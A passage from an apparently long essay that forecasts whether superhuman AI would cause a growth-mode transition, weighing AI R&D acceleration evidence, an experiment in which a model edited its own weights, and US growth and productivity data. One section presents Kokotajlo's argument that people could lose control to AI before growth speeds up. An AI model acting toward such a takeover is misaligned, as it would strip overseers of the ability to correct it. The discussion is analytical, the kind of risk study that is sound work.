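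Some discoveries may also be useful only with more computing power. Many of the algorithms behind recent progress help large systems much more than small ones. If this will always be true of AI, better algorithms would soon stop helping unless companies kept building more data centres. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected computing power to keep growing and so looked for them. If it stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that help smaller systems.

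Tests of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, show a similar pattern of easy gains followed by harder ones. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and each further 1% gain took a person about 16 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed. METR had six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000, and their contributions were small. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. More capable agents could make harder discoveries, so further progress depends on whether AI improves faster than the easy discoveries run out.

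Human work can be a bottleneck too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Claude wrote so much code at Anthropic that people struggled to review it all. This would matter less for AI that surpasses people, because it could review the code itself. It would still need computing power, though World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

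### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Public tests can show how capable an AI system is, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that they can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. To learn that, outsiders need evidence from inside AI companies, and most of it comes from the companies' own reports.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own AI models to make the ratings. The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. Claude might lead a quarter of all projects while the slowest parts of the others still determined the overall pace.

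The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report that Anthropic published the same month, found some speed-up but no sustained twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, puts the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

AI did less well in an independent test of open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This suggests that the agents were weaker at scientific judgement than at programming, though two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic has since released stronger systems. AI did better in Anthropic's own comparison of judgement. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions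 than human researchers about what to do next in 64% of cases, up from 50% for the versions of Claude released in 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

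The estimate varies with the data and the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) is the source of the 1.4 and the widest range in the table.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| An earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
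| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Range across different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers rather than working independently. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but its researchers had changed their minds about this several times and were not confident.

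This evidence warrants caution for several reasons. The tests cover tasks with clear answers, which may overstate progress on messier work, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for such work, though the companies it works with give it free access to their models.

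Surveys of staff produced far larger numbers. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the surveys very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up a worker doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and wording of a similar Anthropic survey.

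Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. The next day, it told investors that the company had met that threshold, but based this on the models it expected to build. Zinner, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

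### Does a doubled pace mean that the loop sustains itself?

A company that works twice as fast has not necessarily started a self-sustaining acceleration. In the equation, a one-time rise in R speeds up progress for a while even if φ + λ is only 0.7. Anthropic's computing power and staff kept growing during the period that METR studied, so METR's figures can't show what would have happened if both had stayed fixed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction with a different mathematical model, in which progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, or become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. If companies learn from each other, progress across the whole industry can become self-amplifying even though it hasn't within any single company.

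Experiments in which AI improves itself directly have not settled the matter. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a November study in which an AI model edited some of its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The best edit raised its score on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session restarted from the original model, so the gains did not build on each other as they would have to in a feedback loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, found that some systems had improved how they produced later updates in limited settings, but none had shown improvement that reliably accelerated.

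People also still choose what to research. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that no publicly disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successor. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that AI could not yet build its successor but thought it might soon, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

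This evidence is most useful for predicting when superhuman AI will arrive. The conditional question assumes it arrives, so the answer depends more on whether discoveries run out and on how far research can advance without more computing power and experiments. We can learn little about either from a year in which human researchers made faster progress with AI assistants.

### From faster AI research to faster economic growth

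Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might have little effect on world product. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The loop needs only narrow capabilities. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as mathematics and programming. It could therefore become extremely good at making AI cheaper to train without getting much better at running a hospital or a building site.

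For the economy to accelerate too, gains in algorithmic efficiency have to keep adding to broad capabilities at about the same rate as before. They might not if companies ran short of data on practical work. But a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn a new job from a few examples, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. The economists thought narrow capabilities were more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

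AI could also do research on everything else the economy produces, which might cause a growth-mode transition even without a self-sustaining loop. Suppose that 10% more research effort eventually raises the world's technology level by 3%. If capital earns a third of income, output growth of 12% a year requires technology to improve by about 8% a year, so research effort would have to grow by about 27% a year. At 12% growth, output doubles three times in about 18 years, and research effort would have to grow more than 70-fold in that time. The world can't train human researchers that quickly, but it might be able to run enough AI researchers, because the stock of AI chips has recently grown much faster than 27% a year.

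The calculation counts an hour of thinking by AI as equal to an hour of research, but in many fields researchers have to wait for physical processes. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever its designers are, and a wheat breeder in most climates gets one or two harvests a year. AI could choose better trials and replace some with simulations, but the remaining trials would limit growth as other bottlenecks do in the wider economy. New inventions also have to reach factories and homes before they raise output.

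Faster growth could in turn pay for more research, because companies and governments could buy more chips, which would make AI more capable and raise output again. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback in a larger version of their model, where it can sustain an acceleration that algorithms alone could not. It works more slowly than the feedback from better algorithms, because it depends on people building power stations and chip factories, which they can chonot to do. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to make future ones more capable, but delays this short would not prevent a transition.

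Much of the effect of AI research on the forecast comes from making machine workers cheaper, which the earlier estimate's 70% chance of cheap machine workers already partly covers. The chance that AI also speeds up research across the economy might justify a further likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A much higher ratio would require good evidence that returns to research stay high outside computing, where experiments are slower and past progress has needed ever more researchers.

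## Checking the forecast against present-day economic data

World product grew by 3.5% in 2025. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). To pass the test for a transition, growth would have to rise to at least about 12% and stay there, so no transition is visible yet.

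Steady growth in 2026 is only weak evidence about the conditional question, because nobody has built AI that surpasses humans in general ability. Suppose the chance of this growth was 95% if such AI would eventually cause a transition, and 99% if it would not. The likelihood ratio is 0.96, which lowers a probability of 30% only to 29%. We can learn more by asking whether today's AI industry resembles the early stage of a new growth mode.

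### A small sector that grows at the new rate

On Hanson's account, a new mode begins as a small part of the economy that already grows at about the rate the whole economy will later reach. If everything else grows by 3% a year, then:

total growth = (1 − w) × 3% + w × g

Here w is the new sector's share of the economy and g is its growth rate. While w is tiny, total growth stays close to 3%.

AI is the obvious candidate for such a sector. In August and September 2026, press reports based partly on unnamed sources put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $135 billion a year, or 0.11% of a world product of roughly $120 trillion. These figures are unaudited run rates, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. The table shows how long a sector of that size would take to affect total growth.

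| Growth of the new sector | Years until total growth reaches 4% | Years until the sector is half the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 12% a year | 56 | 81 |
| 30% a year | 15 | 29 |
| 200% a year (tripling) | 1.4 | 6.4 |

A sector that triples every year doubles about every 7.6 months. If AI kept up that pace until it dominated the economy, world product would double at that rate too. That is much faster than explosive growth, but slower than the doubling every few weeks that Hanson expected.

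Hanson's faster mode would also give less warning. Suppose the new sector doubles every month. Thirty months before it equals the rest of the economy, it is about a billionth as large, with output of roughly $110,000 a year at today's scale, which is too small for any statistical office to notice. Not seeing such a sector in today's data is therefore almost no evidence against Hanson's forecast for the 2030s or later.

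### Will AI slow down like other fast sectors?

Most sectors that grow much faster than the economy slow down before they are large enough to noticeably affect its overall growth. The next table compares two paths for the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as a share of world product, assuming world product grows by 3% a year. On one path, revenue triples every year. On the other, it triples in the first year, and then its growth rate halves each year, from 200% to 100%, 50% and so on.

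| Years from now | Revenue triples every year | Growth rate halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 2 | 0.93% | 0.62% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.91% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 1.1% |

The first path passes 10% soon after the fourth year, while the second never gets much above 1.2%. They still look fairly similar after two years, so we may not be able to tell them apart before about 2029.

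There are already signs of the kind of limit Hanson described, in which a fast sector needs more than the rest of the economy can supply. According to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, American prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades until the AI boom. Businesses in several parts of the country could not find enough construction workers.

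The price rise matters because nearly all the extra growth in Hanson's model of machine workers came from falling computer prices. The shortage may end once chipmakers build more factories, and better algorithms can make AI cheaper even while hardware prices rise. But if hardware prices kept rising for many years, machine workers would be less likely to become cheap enough for a transition.

Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, explains why rapid growth in one sector isn't enough to indicate a new growth mode. He thought a new mode probably begins when a previously blocked feedback loop becomes strong. But if thousands of factors affect growth, there are millions of possible loops. For example, good tutorial videos help people learn skills, including how to make better tutorial videos. Hanson counted only about five transitions, including two before humans existed,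 so he concluded that almost no loops cause one.

The count of loops has the same weakness as a list of 2,000 historical events, because nearly all the entries in both are trivial. Hanson made an exception for machine labour. Factories can often double their physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, so he argued that if they could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the economy could plausibly double every month or so. He was more sceptical of an intelligence explosion, because he thought it might require machines at least as smart as people, and growth from machine labour would already have begun by then.

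If he is right, the sector to watch is factories that produce machine workers and more factories with little human help. The revenue of AI companies is a poor measure of this sector, because a company could sell a great deal of software while people still built every data centre and power station it used.

### What revenue leaves out

World product counts value added rather than revenue. A company's value added is its revenue minus what it spends on other companies' products. If an AI company earns $100 and pays a cloud company $60 for computing, it adds $40 of value. Adding the revenue of both companies would count the $60 twice.

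Some of that value added may also replace output that another company would have produced. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell cited Amazon, whose owner became extremely rich even though people might otherwise have bought much the same things at Walmart for slightly more. He noted that customers of AI companies switch quickly when a competitor releases a better model. A company can therefore spend a lot to win customers without adding much to the economy's total output.

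In other ways, the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic understates the importance of AI. It leaves out every other AI company and most of the chip industry. A business that pays $20 for an AI system may save $200 worth of work, and the whole gain could eventually appear in the business's own output. To measure such gains, we have to look at growth and productivity across the economy.

### Growth and investment in the United States

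If AI is speeding up growth anywhere, the United States is a likely place to see it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Output actually grew about 1.1% over the three months, a pace that would add up to 4.3% if it continued for a year.

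Quarterly U.S. growth swings a lot. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charted rates of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The estimates also change. The BEA first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, lower than the 4.3% in Brown's title. The IMF expects the U.S. economy to grow 2.3% a year in 2026 and 2027.

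AI affects these figures through investment when companies spend money on data centres, chips and software. It may also raise productivity by helping those companies and their customers produce more with the same amount of work. So far, the investment is much easier to see. In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, in software at 9.6% and in research and development at 7.5%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

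Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend 2% of national output on data centres and raise that spending by half in a year, the increase adds one percentage point to growth. If they spend the same higher amount the next year, it adds nothing. An investment boom therefore can't sustain a new growth mode unless the data centres make the rest of the economy grow faster.

Imports make the effect on American growth smaller still. Gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of world product, counts only what a country produces at home. When an American company buys a $1 million server from abroad, statisticians add $1 million of investment and subtract $1 million of imports. The economist Menzie Chinn calculated in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter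 growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. He left out the construction of data centres and power stations, most of which has to happen at home.

Other estimates look inconsistent because they measure different things. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, credited AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Analysts at the firm Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 points off third-quarter American growth, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026).

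| Source | What the estimate covers | Effect on yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slok | AI investment, recent growth | +1.3 points |
| Euler | Imports of AI equipment, third quarter | −1.5 points |
| Chinn | Computer and software investment minus related imports, third quarter | About 0 |
| Oxford Economics | AI investment, forecast made in early 2026 | +0.4 points |

Kommersant's conclusion that AI investment was holding American growth back is misleading, because most of the imports would not have happened without that investment, which had already added a similar amount to growth. Companies also bought some of the imports early to try to avoid a 15% tariff on certain solar and silicon products that was due to begin on 4 December.

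In world product, the imports don't offset the investment, because one country's imports are another country's exports. The IMF raised its forecasts for suppliers of AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. But many other things also affect world growth. The IMF estimated that measures by countries and companies to limit the damage from high oil prices added 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2026, which would otherwise have fallen to 2.5%.

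AI spending may also displace other investment. The National Memo reports that spending on other types of equipment has barely risen in two years, and that construction of business structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Without the AI boom, some of the workers and materials it uses would have produced something else. Consumer spending is also growing faster than wages can explain, probably because richer households are spending some of their gains from rising share prices. If share prices fell, that support for growth would disappear.

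### Is productivity speeding up?

US output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% during the quarter. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

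The increase of 0.7 points is real progress if it lasts, but it is smaller than the rise of about one point in output per worker that accompanied the computer boom of the late 1990s. It also began about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all of it. Even if AI had caused all of it and every other country had the same gain, world growth would rise by less than a tenth of the nine points that a transition requires.

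Revisions make the latest quarters hard to interpret. The BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change as large as the difference between the two longer periods. The BLS will probably raise the third-quarter figure too, because it published that figure before the BEA raised its estimate of output.

The detailed third-quarter data don't suggest that machines have begun to replace workers in physical production. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3%, and hours worked in manufacturing increased. Labour's share of output in the wider business sector fell to 53%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Replacing workers with machines would be expected to lower this share, but many other things affect it, and in Restrepo's model it would have to fall towards zero.

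GDP may also miss part of what AI contributes because it measures new kinds of goods badly, as Trammell's example of the horses illustrated. If AI mainly gives people new products rather than more of the old ones, official growth could look ordinary while people's lives change a lot. But past growth figures have the same defect, and the transitions to farming and industry still show up in them.

Surveys of how many firms use AI are a weaker guide to AI's effect on growth than productivity data, because they count a firm that uses AI to write a few emails the same as one that has automated most of its work. The effect on growth depends on how much work AI does and whether that work was limiting output.

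### Should growth already be speeding up?

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, considered the objection that if AI were about to transform the economy, it should already be speeding up American growth. He found the objection reasonable, especially against forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. His main reply was that growth has mostly accelerated over economic history, so the steady growth of the last two centuries may be a temporary interruption.

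A simpler reply, which doesn't depend on the disputed hyperbolic view, is that growth changed slowly at first in earlier transitions. In *Big tech transitions are slow*, on Roots of Progress, Crawford observed that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. He guessed that the transition to an AI-based economy would take decades, though he still thought that sustained growth of more than 10% a year "seems not-crazy." One reader added that best practice in medicine takes at least a decade to spread through a country's health system.

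The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* stresses that they don't deny the effects could be large. It adds that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered change within decades quite fast.

Crawford extends a pattern in calendar time, from thousands of years to hundreds to tens. Hanson measures transitions against economic growth, and noted in Overcoming Bias that each took less than one doubling time of the previous mode. For the next transition, that would be less than about 15 to 23 years. Hanson expected a much faster last stage than Crawford did, with the economy doubling every month or less after five years.

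Either pattern could hold even if the transition has already begun. One reply to Crawford's argument is that the decades he describes may have already started. If the transition takes 20 years and began in 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the design behind today's language models, then it is nine years in as of 2026. The biggest changes could come soon, because most of the growth in a transition usually comes in its later stages, as it did in England.

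This reply depends on a starting date that we can choose freely. Someone could instead start in 1956, when AI research began as a field, or with the first computers, and conclude that the transition is very slow. Historians can date the start of industrial growth because they know when growth sped up. Nobody knows this for AI, so the reply gives a reason not to rule out a sudden change, but no reason to expect one.

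The argument from slow transitions is mostly about timing, so it has little bearing on the conditional question. It does count against forecasts that superhuman AI will transform the world economy within a year or two of arriving.

### Could the decisive changes come before growth?

Kokotajlo objected to using world product to measure progress towards dangerous AI. He cared about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a catastrophe from AI. He argued that this point could easily come before growth speeds up, because the two require different abilities and take different amounts of time.

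An AI system that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be worth it to someone who wants to win a political struggle. Before AI can speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals, which could take years. A government might also keep its best AI for military use and not sell it.

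Kokotajlo's historical example was the European conquest of other continents. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, and by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, but world economic growth did not speed up dramatically until the nineteenth century. Someone who tracked only world product would have missed a decisive change in who held power.

One reply was that growth in the leading countries had already become unusually fast. Between 1500 and 1700, the population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by about 0.39% a year, while the world's grew by about 0.18%. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world product, and that the example supported him less than he had thought. But part of England's growth was a recovery from the plague.

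His objection means that steady growth shouldn't reassure people who worry about an AI takeover, though the objection doesn't make a growth-mode transition more or less likely. It also applies to using growth to forecast when AI will arrive, since growth is an effect of what AI can do and may lag behind it. He compared such forecasts to predicting fossil fuel use from the trend in global temperature.

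### Published forecasts

Growth forecasts can differ greatly because they answer different questions. The IMF forecasts growth over the next year or two, without assuming that anyone builds superhuman AI. Crawford, Karnofsky and Hanson described what might happen if AI became far more capable.

| Forecaster | What the forecast assumes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026 | Nothing about superhuman AI | 3.4% world growth in 2027 |
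| Crawford | An "intelligence age" follows the industrial one | More than 10% a year is plausible |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI can automate nearly all the work of speeding up science | Possibly 100% a year or more |
| Hanson | Machines can replace almost all workers | Doubling every month or so is plausible |

The forecasts in the table are consistent with one another, so the IMF's forecast isn't evidence that the others are wrong. The last three describe how fast growth could be, not how probable that growth is, so a forecaster could accept all three and still think slower growth is more likely.

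For the same reason, a low forecast of growth by a certain date may reflect only doubt that superhuman AI will arrive by then. Karnofsky gave a chance of about two thirds that AI able to automate scientific progress would arrive by 2100. He also summarised a report that put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at 20%, based on little more than the length and scale of past AI research. If two forecasters agree that such AI would have a 30% chance of causing a transition, the one who uses Karnofsky's figure will put the chance that it arrives by 2100 and causes one at about 20%, while the one who uses the report's figure will put it at 6%.

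Davidson estimated AI's arrival and its effect separately, and surveys of economists should too. Answers to a question about average growth until 2100 combine respondents' views on AI's arrival, its economic effects and everything else that might happen. A better question would define the AI system, assume that it exists, and ask for the probability that the world economy will grow by more than 12% a year for three doublings.

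### What should change the estimate?

The test for a transition takes many years. If world growth jumped to 12% in 2027 and stayed there, output would not finish its third doubling until about 2045. Forecasters therefore need earlier evidence.

| Observation | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI's value added passes 3% of world product and still more than doubles every year | Raise | The American computer industry reached only about 2.5% of output in its boom |
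| Hardware prices fall again while demand keeps growing | Raise | Cheap machine workers are a condition for fast growth |
| Productivity speeds up for years in construction, health care and manufacturing | Raise | These are the kinds of work most likely to hold growth back |
| A rich country grows by more than 6% a year for five years, without a slump to recover from | Raise | Catching up can't explain it |
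| Spending on AI levels off and productivity growth returns to 1.5% | Lower slightly | The boom came mostly from investment |
| AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people for ten years, and world growth stays near 3% | Lower a lot | This comes close to testing the conditional question itself |
| One or two quarters of fast growth | None | Ordinary growth swings this much |

A crash in AI investment would be only weak evidence against a faster mode of growth. Investors could lose money because competition pushed prices down, even if AI was replacing a great deal of human work. A crash would delay superhuman AI, but we would learn little from it about what such AI would do once it existed.

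The sooner a transition would show up in growth data, the more ten years of steady growth should lower the estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts at 30% and thinks 60% of transitions would be visible in world growth within ten years of AI's arrival. If nothing appears by then, the probability falls to about 15%. Someone who agrees with Crawford that transitions take decades might expect only 10% to be visible that early, and would lower the estimate only to 28%. Forecasters should decide which of these they believe before the data arrive, because it is easy to conclude afterwards that the transition was always going to be slow.
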